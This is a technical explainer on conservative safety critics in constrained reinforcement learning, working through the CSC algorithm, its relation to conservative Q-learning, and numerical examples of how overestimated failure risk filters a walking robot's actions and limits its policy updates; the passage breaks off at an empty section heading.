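# Conservative safety critics: overestimating the risk of untried actions in reinforcement learning

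## Constrained reinforcement learning and safety critics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A four-legged robot can learn to walk this way. The agent tries leg movements, receives a reward for speed, and shifts towards the movements that earned more. In a simulator, errors do no damage, but a physical robot that falls while running may break. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with the example of a quadruped that crashes and is then too damaged for further trials.

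Research on safe exploration counts failures during training as well as those of the final policy, because a robot can break its hardware before it learns to walk well. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) likewise require the agent to avoid hazards throughout exploration and learning, and cite wear on a robot's parts as one reason.

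A safety critic is a learned function that estimates, before the agent acts, how likely a proposed action is to lead to a failure. Designers train a conservative safety critic to overestimate that likelihood, so that actions the agent has rarely tried look dangerous. Bharadhwaj and colleagues built an algorithm called CSC around such a critic.

### The constrained decision problem

At each time step, the agent observes a state s (for the robot, its joint angles, speed and tilt) and takes an action a (the commands to the motors). It then receives a reward r and observes a new state s′. The policy π is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that computes a probability for each possible action. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to a fall or a time limit, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many formulas discount future rewards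 by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal, the cost, and a limit on it. Writing J(π) for the expected return of a policy and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, the problem is:

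maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ χ

The cost can be anything that adds up over time. In Stooke and colleagues' simulated tasks, a robot incurs cost whenever it touches a hazard, but the episode continues, and the limits range from 25 to 200 per episode. Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the cost to 1 for a catastrophic failure, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The total cost of an episode is then either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of failure, and χ is the highest probability the designer allows. If χ is 0.03, an average of three episodes in a hundred may fail.

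The constraint as written applies to a single policy, so an algorithm could violate it many times during training and still satisfy it at the end. Stooke and colleagues therefore restate the problem so that, ideally, every intermediate policy stays within the limit, which is also the aim of CSC.

The constraint also applies to an average. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that an agent can keep its total cost below the limit and still violate safety at particular steps. When failure is all-or-nothing, averaging can hide which starting conditions are dangerous. If a robot starts half its episodes on flat ground, where it never falls, and half on gravel, where it falls 6% of the time, it exactly meets a limit of 0.03, and nothing in the CMDP shows that all the falls happen on gravel.

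### What a safety critic estimates

To compare actions, the agent estimates what each one leads to. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The value V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that the policy might choose in s, and the advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The corresponding functions for cost are Q_C, V_C and A_C. If the policy has a 0.10 chance of falling from some state, and lunging forward raises the chance to 0.16, the lunge has a cost advantage of 0.06, which means it is riskier than the policy's average action in that state.

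A safety critic is a neural network that approximates Q_C. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define theirs as an estimate of the probability that the policy will fail in the future if it takes action a in state s. In a failure state the value is 1. In any other state it obeys a Bellman equation, which ties the value at one step to the values at the next:

Q_C(s, a) = γ · E[ Q_C(s′, a′) ]

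Here E is the average over the possible next states s′ and the actions a′ that the policy would take there. Suppose a step on loose ground makes the robot fall at once with probability 0.2, and otherwise leaves it in a stable stance from which its risk is 0.05. Without the discount, the risk of the step is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The discount gives distant failures less weight, so the output is a probability of failure weighted towards the near future. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a fall that is certain to come a hundred steps later counts as a risk of only about 0.37.

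The training data come from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions as entries containing a state, the action taken, the next state, the reward and the cost. In a Bellman update, the algorithm draws entries from the buffer, computes the right-hand side of the equation with the critic's current estimates, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides. Updates therefore spread the estimated risk of a fall back to the stumble before it and the misplaced foot before that. Because the critic learns largely from its own earlier estimates, an error at one state also spreads to the states that lead there.

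### Paying for cost with a multiplier

Many algorithms for CMDPs do not judge single actions before the agent takes them. Zhang and colleagues describe the Lagrangian method as the most widely used approach, and it works by putting a price on cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − χ)

The policy update tries to increase the whole expression, so a larger multiplier λ makes failures count more heavily against reward. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm measures the cost J_C(π) and adds a fixed step size times the excess, J_C(π) − χ, to λ, keeping λ at or above zero.

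Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.03, the step size is 10 and the multiplier λ starts at 0. The robot falls in 13% of the first batch of episodes, so λ rises to 1.0. With this penalty, the robot falls in 8% of the next batch, and λ rises to 1.5. In the third batch the rate is 2%, which is within the limit, and λ drops to 1.4. The multiplier had no effect until the robot had fallen, and it is still close to its peak when the failure rate is already acceptable. The policy then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, λ declines, and the robot can start falling again.

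Stooke and colleagues observed this cycle in practice. In most of the environments they tried from Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, the cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly. They point out that λ is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and that it lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Other researchers had proved that, under certain assumptions, the method converges to an optimal policy that stays within the limit. Those proofs require λ to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

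When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size for the multiplier λ, the oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but the return also fell because λ swung between extremes. Their remedy, which damped the oscillations and kept returns high, adds one term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that includes both the classic update rule and that of Stooke and colleagues as special cases. Zhang and colleagues say that Stooke and colleagues' remedy often fails to beat the plain update in practice.

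All these rules take measured cost as their input. Even the term for rising cost, which can act before the limit is passed, responds only after some cost has risen. With an all-or-nothing failure signal, cost rises only when the robot falls. Unlike the multiplier, a safety critic can reject a specific action in a specific state before the motors move. The two can be used together, as in CSC, which also has a multiplier in its policy update and uses the critic's estimate of risk in the penalty.

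### The first failures

Before the robot's first fall, every cost in the replay buffer is 0, so a critic that outputs 0 for every action fits the data perfectly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that with only a binary failure signal and no earlier data, the agent must fail a few times in training. Strictly speaking, a lucky agent might never fall, but it would then have learned nothing about falling. The realistic aim is a low number of failures. A graded cost, such as one that grows as the robot tilts, could give earlier warning, but someone has to design it, while a binary signal requires almost no work from the user.

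Some of the failures a critic learns from can happen outside the target task. Srinivasan and colleagues first train their critic in a setting where accidents are tolerable, then use it in the task where they matter. For the first stage, they suggest simulation, a slow-moving robot, a human standing by, or records of past accidents. CSC can likewise start with older data in its buffer. Both methods still need examples of failure, but some can come from settings where failure does less harm. The critic's usefulness then depends on how closely the practice setting resembles the real one.

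### Why ordinary critics tend to err low

Once the buffer holds some failures, the critic can produce useful estimates of risk, but they will contain errors. Overestimates and underestimates do not cancel out, because the agent uses the estimates to choose its actions.

Suppose two actions each carry a true risk of 0.10. The critic's estimate for each is off by 0.05, up or down with equal chance, and the two errors are independent. Each estimate is right on average. Now let the agent take the action with the lower estimate. There are four equally likely cases:

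| Estimate for the first action | Estimate for the second action | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The average of the last column is 0.075, a quarter below the true risk of 0.10. The gap widens as the number of actions grows. The expected minimum is about 0.056 with four such actions and barely above 0.05 with ten, since at least one of the ten estimates is almost certain to be too low.

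Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, give the general form, which they take from earlier work by Thrun and Schwartz:

E[ min over a′ of (Q_C(s′, a′) + noise) ] ≤ min over a′ of Q_C(s′, a′)

An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated risk tends to pick one whose risk is underestimated. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the opposite bias, in which the agent picks the action with the highest estimated return and that estimate tends to be too high. Underestimating risk is more serious, because it leads a robot into states where it falls, whereas overestimating reward mostly wastes time. If the training update uses the lowest risk estimate as its target, the error also spreads to the estimates for earlier steps.

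The argument is clearest for algorithms that take an explicit minimum over actions. Algorithms with a separate policy network, such as CSC, do not do this, but Gao and colleagues argue that the policy update has a similar effect. When the agent is over its limit, the update pushes the policy towards actions with low estimated cost, including those the critic has mistakenly scored too low. The formal statement they give covers sufficiently small updates and assumes that the critic does not, on average, overestimate the cost of the policy that the true costs would have produced. A critic that overestimates enough breaks this assumption, which is roughly the reason for building one.

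Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a safety critic can also overestimate risk if it is trained on everything in the buffer. The buffer still contains actions from the poor policies used early in training, so a careful action may look risky because a reckless one followed it. Whether overestimation or underestimation dominates has to be measured, and Gao and colleagues found that estimates were consistently too low in the two algorithms they checked.

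The network's estimates may also be far too high or too low for rarely tried actions, because it has little data on them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent corrects an overly optimistic estimate by trying the action and observing the result. Correcting a safety critic's estimate this way may cause a fall.

### Conservative Q-learning

A method for making estimates cautious about unfamiliar actions already existed, for rewards. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked on agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything for themselves. Such an agent drifts towards actions that the data do not contain and that the Q-function happens to overrate, and no experience ever corrects it. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the usual training objective. The algorithm minimises:

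α · ( average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the actions in the data ) + ½ · (average squared Bellman error)

The first term lowers the value of actions the policy currently favours, the second raises the value of actions in the data, and the weight α sets how strongly they do so. The two terms cancel where the policy and the data agree. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman error constrains the values of actions in the data, so with a suitable α the penalty mainly affects other actions.

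Suppose that in some state the data contain action A nine times in ten and action B once in ten, while the current policy picks each half the time. If the values are stored in a table, one exact update with α = 0.1 lowers the value of B by 0.4 and raises that of A by about 0.04. The average value over the policy's choices drops by about 0.18, although A is now slightly overestimated. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, and with high probability, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, though the estimate for a single action may be. The α required shrinks as the amount of data grows.

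The CQL penalty makes reward estimates cautious by lowering them. A cautious estimate of the probability of failure should instead err on the high side, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the penalty.

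## How the critic is trained to overestimate risk

CSC trains its critic on transitions from the replay buffer. For each state s in a batch, the buffer supplies the action a that the agent took there, and the algorithm also samples an action a_π from the current policy. The robot does not carry out a_π, because training only needs the critic's estimate for it. Bharadhwaj and colleagues adjust the critic to minimise:

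α · ( E[Q_C(s, a)] − E[Q_C(s, a_π)] ) + ½ · E[ (Q_C(s, a) − y)² ]

E is an average over the batch. The Bellman target y combines the recorded cost with the critic's previous estimate of the risk from the next state onwards.

This is the CQL penalty with its sign reversed, so training raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would take and lowers that of recorded actions. As in CQL, the squared error pulls the estimates for recorded actions back towards their Bellman targets, which keeps them tied to the falls that actually happened.

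Suppose the robot has mostly taken careful steps in some state, and its policy has begun to favour lunging forward. The penalty raises the estimated risk of the lunge and lowers that of the careful step. It would do so even if careful steps had caused more falls, because it depends only on how often the policy chooses each action and how often that action appears in the buffer.

### The result of one update

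The critic is a neural network, but the effect of the objective is easiest to see in a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Let β(a|s) be the share of the buffer's entries for state s in which the agent took action a. The estimate Q for that action then contributes the following to the objective:

α · ( β(a|s) − π(a|s) ) · Q + ½ · β(a|s) · (Q − y)²

At the minimum the derivative with respect to Q is zero:

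α · ( β(a|s) − π(a|s) ) + β(a|s) · (Q − y) = 0

Dividing by β(a|s) and rearranging gives the new estimate:

new Q_C(s, a) = y + α · ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

The critic's risk estimate rises by 4α for an action that the policy takes five times as often as it appears in the buffer, and falls by α/2 for one that the policy takes half as often.

In the table below, 90% of the buffer's actions for one state are careful steps and 10% are lunges, while the current policy chooses each action half the time. The Bellman targets are 0.05 for the careful step and 0.10 for the lunge.

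| | Careful step | Lunge | Average over the policy's actions | Average over the buffer's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman target | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.055 |
| Estimate with α = 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.164 | 0.055 |
| Estimate with α = 0.5 | −0.17 | 2.1 | 0.96 | 0.055 |

With α = 0.05, the policy's estimated risk more than doubles. The average estimated risk over the buffer's actions does not change, because the increase for the lunge and the decrease for the careful step cancel when weighted by β.

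With α = 0.5, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used in their experiments, neither estimate is a valid probability. They cap Q_C at 1, which lowers the lunge's estimate from 2.1 to 1. The careful step's estimate is negative, so it would also need a floor at 0.

The cap can undo the overestimation. Suppose the robot is already off balance, with targets of 0.5 for the careful step and 0.9 for the lunge, which average 0.70 over the policy's actions. With α = 0.5, the update lowers the careful step to 0.28 and raises the lunge to 2.9. Capping the lunge at 1 brings the average to 0.64, below the original 0.70. The increase for the lunge would have outweighed the decrease for the careful step, but the cap removed most of it.

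Bharadhwaj and colleagues also interpret the penalty as an advantage. If the buffer held only actions from the previous policy, the difference between the two averages would be the extra risk of switching from that policy to the current one. In the example, this extra risk is 0.02 under the targets, and the update with α = 0.05 raises it to 0.109. CSC uses cost advantages to limit its policy updates, so exaggerating the difference makes the agent slower to adopt new behaviour. The interpretation is approximate because the buffer accumulates actions from all earlier policies and may also hold older data.

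### Familiar actions can look too safe

Averaging the change over the policy's actions gives α · D(s), where

D(s) = Σ over a of ( π(a|s) − β(a|s) )² / β(a|s)

D(s) is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers, so it is never negative, and the policy's average estimated risk cannot go down. Individual estimates still can, as the careful step's did. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021), which compares several ways to train safety critics, describes CSC's objective as conservative in expectation but not at every point.

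The critic's risk estimates go down for actions that are more common in the buffer than under the current policy. These are often well-tested actions for which a small underestimate does little harm. However, the policy may have moved away from an action because it was dangerous, and underestimating its risk could then do more harm.

Suppose that, for some state, 60% of the actions in the buffer are lunges from early policies, with a target of 0.40, and the other 40% are careful steps, with a target of 0.05. The current policy lunges only 10% of the time. With α = 0.5, the update lowers the estimate for the lunge to about −0.02 and raises the estimate for the careful step to about 0.68. The policy's average estimated risk rises from 0.085 to 0.61, so the critic is conservative on average, but it now ranks the lunge as safer. This reversal happens for any α above about 0.17. With α = 0.05,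 the estimates are 0.36 for the lunge and 0.11 for the careful step, so the order stays correct. The distortion also fades as the buffer fills with careful steps.

It made sense for Kumar and colleagues to bound only the average, because an offline agent uses its Q-function to evaluate and improve a whole policy. They needed a cautious value for that policy and wanted to avoid the extra pessimism of bounding every action. CSC also uses its critic to accept or reject single actions. If it accepts a lunge because the risk estimate for lunging is too low, a high estimate for the careful step does not help.

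Kumar and colleagues also analyse a simpler penalty, which lowers the values of the policy's actions without raising the values of actions in the data. With the sign reversed, the solution is y + α · π(a|s)/β(a|s), which is never below the target. In the original example with α = 0.05, the careful step would get 0.078 and the lunge 0.35, and the policy's average would be 0.21 instead of 0.164.

This version protects every action, but it adds α to every estimate even when the policy and the buffer match. Bellman updates then carry the surplus back from each step to the one before. In a long episode it could build up to α/(1 − γ), which is 5 for α = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, so the critic would rate every action at the cap of 1.

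### When the policy and the buffer agree

Like CQL's penalty, CSC's cancels out when the policy and the buffer agree, and the overestimation disappears. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the corresponding gap in CQL, D(s), as the Pearson χ² divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. (It has no connection with the failure limit χ.)

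D(s) does not depend on how many times the agent has visited the state. The critic adds no caution in a stance the robot has been in only ten times, always under its current policy, even though ten attempts are too few to estimate the risk of a rare fall. It adds a lot of caution in a stance the robot has been in a million times if the policy has changed since then. The penalty therefore measures how much the policy has changed relative to the data, which is only loosely related to how uncertain the estimate is. *Safe But Not Sorry*, by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, instead adjusts conservatism according to the critic's uncertainty.

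CSC also limits each policy update to a KL divergence of 0.01 from the previous policy. KL divergence is another measure of the difference between distributions, and for small changes D is roughly twice as large. If the buffer held only actions from the previous policy, D would be at most about 0.02 on average, and a single critic update with α = 0.5 would add about 0.01 to the policy's estimated risk. A real buffer also holds older actions, which would usually make D larger.

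Small increases can still add up through the Bellman updates. If D were 0.02 at every step of a very long episode, a fully trained critic with α = 0.5 would overestimate the risk by about 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the whole range of a probability. If D were 1.78 at every step, as in the original example, even α = 0.05 would push the estimates to the cap.

If a critic's estimates have all reached the cap, they are the same for safe and dangerous actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that if α is too large, the agent's filter might reject every action, and the agent would stop acting. Other designers try to prevent overestimation. *Safety Modulation* (2025), for example, adds a regularisation term to its safety critic.

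### Actions missing from the buffer

The solution for a single update divides by β(a|s), so it does not apply to an action that the buffer lacks for that state. If the policy might take such an action, the objective pushes its estimated risk up, and no Bellman target pulls it back down. In a table, the estimate would rise until it reached the cap. If the policy never takes the action, the objective does not involve its estimate, so the table entry keeps its initial value.

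If the policy has stopped taking a rare action, the critic estimates that action's risk as lower than the data indicate. The action's ratio π/β is 0, so its estimate becomes y − α. In the original example, if the policy always chooses the careful step and α = 0.05, the estimate for the lunge drops from 0.10 to 0.05, while the estimate for the careful step rises from 0.05 to 0.056. The critic then rates the lunge as slightly safer than the careful step, even though its target risk is twice as high.

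Training raises a conservative safety critic's risk estimate for an untried action only if the current policy would choose that action. This limitation matters little while the policy stays the same, because CSC's filter examines only actions that the policy proposes. But when an update moves the policy towards an action it previously ignored, the critic may underestimate that action's risk until later updates raise the estimate.

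The filter can also make the critic more pessimistic. When the filter rejects an action, that action does not enter the buffer, but the policy may keep proposing it. The ratio π/β then grows, and each critic update further raises its risk estimate for that action.

A real robot has continuous joint angles and motor commands, so exactly the same state and action almost never recur, and the buffer has no exact match for nearly every action sampled from the policy. The estimates don't all rise to the cap because a neural network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If the policy samples an action close to a recorded one, the upward and downward pushes nearly cancel, and the Bellman target holds the estimates for both actions in place. If the sampled action is far from anything in the buffer, little opposes the upward push. The formula does not determine how close the actions must be for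 the pushes to nearly cancel, since that depends on the network and its training.

### The log-sum-exp penalty

Kumar and colleagues derive another version of CQL, called CQL(H), in which the penalty does not depend on the current policy. They choose the distribution of actions that maximizes the penalty plus a bonus for spreading the distribution out. For rewards, this distribution gives each action a weight proportional to exp(Q), and log Σ exp(Q) replaces the average Q over the policy's actions.

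For a safety critic, the estimates that most need correcting are the low ones, so the weights should be proportional to exp(−Q_C). The objective is then:

α · ( log Σ over a of exp(−Q_C(s, a)) + E[Q_C(s, a)] ) + ½ · E[ (Q_C(s, a) − y)² ]

The logarithm shrinks when any estimate rises, so this term raises the estimates for all actions, most of all for those that look safest. The term for the buffer's actions lowers their estimates, as before. The solution for one update has the same form as CSC's, with the policy's probabilities replaced by the weights exp(−Q_C), scaled to sum to 1.

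In the original example with α = 0.05, the estimates become about 0.031 for the careful step and 0.27 for the lunge. These are close to CSC's 0.028 and 0.30 because the policy in that example chose both actions equally often. If the policy always takes the careful step, CSC's estimate for the lunge drops to 0.05, while the log-sum-exp estimate stays at 0.27. The log-sum-exp critic would therefore already have the higher estimate if a later policy returned to the lunge. The drawback is that some of its pessimism goes to actions that no policy may ever choose.

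The log-sum-exp penalty also spreads its weight more evenly across actions when the critic estimates probabilities rather than returns. Estimates between 0 and 1 give weights between 1 and about 0.37, so the penalty pushes up the estimate for the safest-looking action at most 2.7 times as strongly as the estimate for the most dangerous-looking one. With returns in the hundreds, almost all the weight would fall on the few highest-valued actions.

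Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe their update as similar to reversing the sign of α in "Equation 2 of CQL(H)", which mixes two versions of CQL. Equation 2 in the CQL paper averages over a chosen distribution of actions, while CQL(H) is the log-sum-exp form in equation 4. The objective printed in the CSC paper averages over actions sampled from the current policy, so it uses the form in equation 2.

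Reversing the sign of α works only when the penalty uses an average, so implementers need to know which form is meant. With the average, reversing the sign gives the same penalty as replacing Q with −Q_C. With the log-sum-exp, it gives −log Σ exp(Q_C). Minimising this term raises the risk estimates most for actions already estimated to be dangerous, and least for those whose risk may be underestimated.

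The signs are easy to get wrong when CQL is written for costs. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) correctly explains that this version should raise the estimated cost of actions outside the data, but its printed objective subtracts log Σ exp(−Q) where it should add it. Minimising that formula as written would lower the estimates for all actions.

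When actions are continuous, an algorithm cannot sum over all of them and has to estimate the logarithm from samples. Kumar and colleagues found that these estimates vary widely when actions have many dimensions. A variant that samples actions from the previous policy and gives more weight to those with higher values was sometimes more stable.

*Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Asayesh, Darani and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampled version of the log-sum-exp penalty to prepare robot arms for online learning. Its critic estimates reward, so the penalty lowers the critic's values. The method relaxes the penalty for actions that should bring the robot's hand closer to a position predicted from human demonstrations, so that the penalty applies mainly to actions that lead elsewhere.

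### What the CQL theorems guarantee for costs

CSC's objective is the same as CQL's for an agent whose reward is minus the cost. Replacing Q with −Q_C turns one into the other, and a lower bound on the value of −cost is an upper bound on the cost. The theorems of Kumar and colleagues therefore carry over without a new proof. For the form that CSC uses, the reversed theorem states that, with high probability and for every state in the buffer:

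estimated V_C(s) ≥ true V_C(s) + α · (sum of D) − (sum of sampling error)

Both sums run over the states the policy is expected to visit from s onwards, with later states discounted. The theorem requires that the actions whose estimates are raised come from the policy under evaluation, and that those whose estimates are lowered come from the buffer's distribution. CSC's objective meets both requirements. Kumar and colleagues prove that the bound can fail for some policies if the second group of actions comes from any other distribution.

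The weight α must also be large enough to outweigh the sampling error from the buffer's limited number of outcomes. Suppose the robot has lunged twice from some stance and stayed upright both times. The estimated immediate risk of a lunge is then 0, but a true risk of 0.3 would produce the same record about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The penalty has to make up the difference between the estimated risk and the true one. With unlimited data, any positive α would be large enough.

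The required α is proportional to 1/(D · √n), where n is the number of visits to the state. It falls with more data and rises as the policy and the buffer agree more closely. For the same number of visits, α must be about 90 times as large at D = 0.02 as at D = 1.78, the value in the example. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' condition on α contains the same factor 1/D, but there D is measured between two successive policies, and the worst state determines the required α. Their limit on policy changes therefore raises the required α, and if the two policies coincide in even one relevant state, no finite α meets the condition.

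The basic theorem also assumes that the critic stores its values in a table and is trained to convergence for a fixed policy. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear models, and to neural networks under an approximation that treats their training as nearly linear. In both cases α must also be large enough to cover the errors the model makes because it cannot represent the true values exactly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that the bounds also hold for online training. This is true in principle for each policy and the buffer available at the time, but CSC alternates between small updates to the critic, the policy and the multiplier λ, so the policy always changes before the critic has converged.

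Even when all the conditions hold, the bound applies to the discounted risk, which can be far below the actual risk. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to fall 300 steps later has a true V_C of about 0.05, so an estimate of 0.20 would count as conservative. A delay this long is possible in Bharadhwaj and colleagues' experiments, where episodes last up to 500 steps.

The guarantee also covers only states in the buffer. CQL was designed to handle unfamiliar actions in familiar states. An offline agent encounters no new states during training, but an exploring robot encounters them constantly. When the robot first steps onto gravel, the critic has not been trained on gravel states with either the Bellman targets or the penalty, so its estimate depends entirely on how the network generalises from other ground.

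## How the critic restrains the agent's actions and updates

CSC's critic screens each action before the robot carries it out and supplies the risk estimate that limits each policy update. In each training epoch, the robot attempts a number of episodes under one fixed policy, then the algorithm alternates small updates to the policy, the critic and the multiplier λ. The next epoch starts with the new policy.

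At each time step, the algorithm draws an action from the policy and the critic estimates the action's risk, Q_C(s, a). If the estimate is no higher than the execution threshold ε, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the algorithm draws another action. After the robot acts, the algorithm stores the result in the replay buffer.

### The execution threshold

Bharadhwaj and colleagues recompute the threshold from the failures in the previous epoch:

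ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − failures per episode in the previous epoch)

With γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.03, ε is at most 0.0003. If an epoch has 100 episodes, ε is 0.0003 after an epoch without falls, 0.0002 after one fall and 0 after three. After four falls it is −0.0001, and since a probability can't be negative, no valid estimate can pass. The threshold varies more when epochs are short. In an epoch of ten episodes, one fall is a failure rate of 0.1, which makes ε −0.0007.

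For the first epoch, the algorithm sets the previous failure rate to χ, so ε starts at 0. An action can then pass only if the critic's output is zero or negative. The conservative penalty can produce negative outputs for familiar actions.

Implementers also need to check how they count failures, because the text defines the failure rate as an average over episodes but the printed algorithm stores a sum. With the sum, one fall would make ε equal to −0.0097 regardless of the number of episodes.

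The threshold is so low because it comes from a limit on the cost advantage, which is an action's extra risk over the policy's average. For the next policy to stay within χ, its average cost advantage must be at most (1 − γ)(χ − failure rate). CSC's filter applies the same limit to Q_C, an action's whole future risk. This is valid as a precaution, since the extra risk can't exceed the whole risk, but it is much stricter.

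The threshold ε is strict even for a policy that exactly meets the limit. If the policy falls in 3% of its 500-step episodes, and is equally likely to fall at any step, its discounted risk at the start of an episode is about 0.006, which is 20 times the highest possible ε of 0.0003. Even a perfectly accurate critic would reject most of this policy's actions, and a conservative one would reject more. To bring the starting risk down to 0.0003, the policy could fall in only about 0.15% of episodes. In tasks where only a few states are dangerous, the critic would accept more actions elsewhere, but for a walking robot it would probably reject most actions.

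### Redrawing rejected actions

To avoid endless redrawing, Bharadhwaj and colleagues run the loop for 100 iterations. Among the actions that pass, they choose the one with the lowest estimated risk. If none passes, they choose the lowest of all, although it is above the threshold. (This exception weakens the guarantee on failures.)

Read literally, the description means that both branches choose the same action. If any of the 100 actions passes, the one with the lowest estimate also passes, so the robot takes that action whatever the value of ε. This is an inference from the wording, and the code behind the experiments may work differently. In the pseudocode, the robot carries out the first action that passes, so ε would determine when it stops drawing actions.

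On the literal reading, only the ranking of the actions by estimated risk matters. In the earlier state where the policy chooses a careful step or a lunge with equal probability, the Bellman targets for the risk were 0.05 and 0.10, and the penalty with α = 0.05 changed them to 0.028 and 0.30. The robot takes the careful step with either pair of estimates, so the overestimation does not change its choice. In the example where the penalty reversed the order, the robot would lunge every time, although the policy proposes a lunge only 10% of the time.

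Choosing the lowest of 100 estimates also makes the robot's behaviour differ considerably from its policy. An action that the policy proposes 1% of the time has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, so if it has the lowest estimated risk, the robot will take it in 63% of its visits to that state. Choosing this way also favours actions whose risk the critic has underestimated, as in the earlier example of choosing between noisy estimates, but with up to 100 candidates.

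The collected data is described in the algorithm as on-policy, meaning that the actions come from the policy being updated, but strictly speaking this is no longer true after the critic has filtered them. The failure rate that sets ε also depends on both the policy and the filter, and the same policy might fail more often without the filter.

Srinivasan and colleagues use a filter in which the level of the risk estimates clearly matters. Their algorithm also draws a set of actions and discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, but it then samples from the rest, favoring those more probable under the policy. It takes the action with the lowest estimated risk only if none passes. In their experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect for the rest of the episode.

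Their thresholds are also far higher than CSC's. In a navigation task with a narrow path between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and went straight between the pits with a threshold of 0.2. While first training the critic, they look for actions just below the threshold, because those give the critic the most information about where the boundary lies. The literal version of CSC's rule instead collects data from the actions that already look safest.

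*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) also draws a set of actions and uses a conservative cost critic to help choose among them. In all three methods the candidates come from the policy, so if the robot is tipping over and the policy has not learned a recovery step, drawing again is unlikely to find one.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) trains a separate safety policy to get the agent out of danger. A risk function estimates whether that policy could still do so. The safety policy takes control when the risk of its own action passes one threshold, and the ordinary policy regains control once the risk of its proposed action drops below a second threshold. This requires training a second policy, but the agent is no longer limited to actions the ordinary policy proposes.

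### The policy update

After the episodes, CSC looks for a policy with a higher return that stays close to the old one and within the failure limit. Let A_R be the reward advantage, Â_C the cost advantage according to the conservative critic, and V̂_C the measured failure rate. The problem is:

maximise E[A_R(s, a)]

subject to V̂_C + E[Â_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ χ

and average KL divergence from the old policy ≤ δ

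The averages are over the states that the old policy visits and the actions that the new policy would take there. The second term in the failure constraint predicts how much the new policy would change the failure rate. Dividing by 1 − γ, which for γ = 0.99 means multiplying by 100, turns an average change per step into a change per episode.

If the robot fell in 2% of its last episodes and the limit is 3%, the average cost advantage can be at most 0.0001. A new policy with a true average of 0.00008 would have a predicted failure rate of 2.8%, which is within the limit. If the conservative critic overestimates the average as 0.00015, the predicted rate is 3.5%, and the constraint rules the policy out.

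The critic's overestimates affect the agent's updates only if they are larger for some actions than for others. If the critic overestimated every action in a state by the same amount, the error would cancel when the algorithm subtracts the state's average risk. The conservative penalty raises some actions' estimates more than others, so its effect remains after the subtraction.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues solve the problem with a multiplier:

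max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of E[A_R] − λ · ( V̂_C + E[Â_C] / (1 − γ) − χ )

with the KL limit still in force. CSC is therefore itself a Lagrangian method, with a pessimistic critic in the penalty and a filter on the actions. When later studies compare CSC with "Lagrangian methods", they are testing these two additions, along with any differences in the policy update.

Pessimism can change what the policy learns even when it doesn't change the filter's choice. In the policy gradient, each action's score is its reward advantage minus λ/(1 − γ) times its cost advantage. Suppose lunging has a reward advantage of 0.4 and λ is 0.05, so the weight on cost is 5. Under the Bellman targets in the example above, the lunge's cost advantage is 0.025 and its score is about 0.28, so the update makes lunging more likely. The conservative estimates raise the cost advantage to 0.136, which lowers the score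 to about −0.28, so the update makes lunging less likely.

The trust region determines how far the update moves in the direction given by the score. CSC approximates the KL divergence by a quadratic function of the change in the network's parameters and calculates the step that would reach the limit of δ = 0.01. It first tries 70% of that step and checks the actual divergence. If the divergence is too large, the algorithm shortens the step and tries again, up to 20 times. If every attempt fails, it keeps the old policy. The check covers only the KL limit, so CSC can accept a step whose predicted failure rate is above χ and rely on the multiplier to correct it later.

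### The multiplier update

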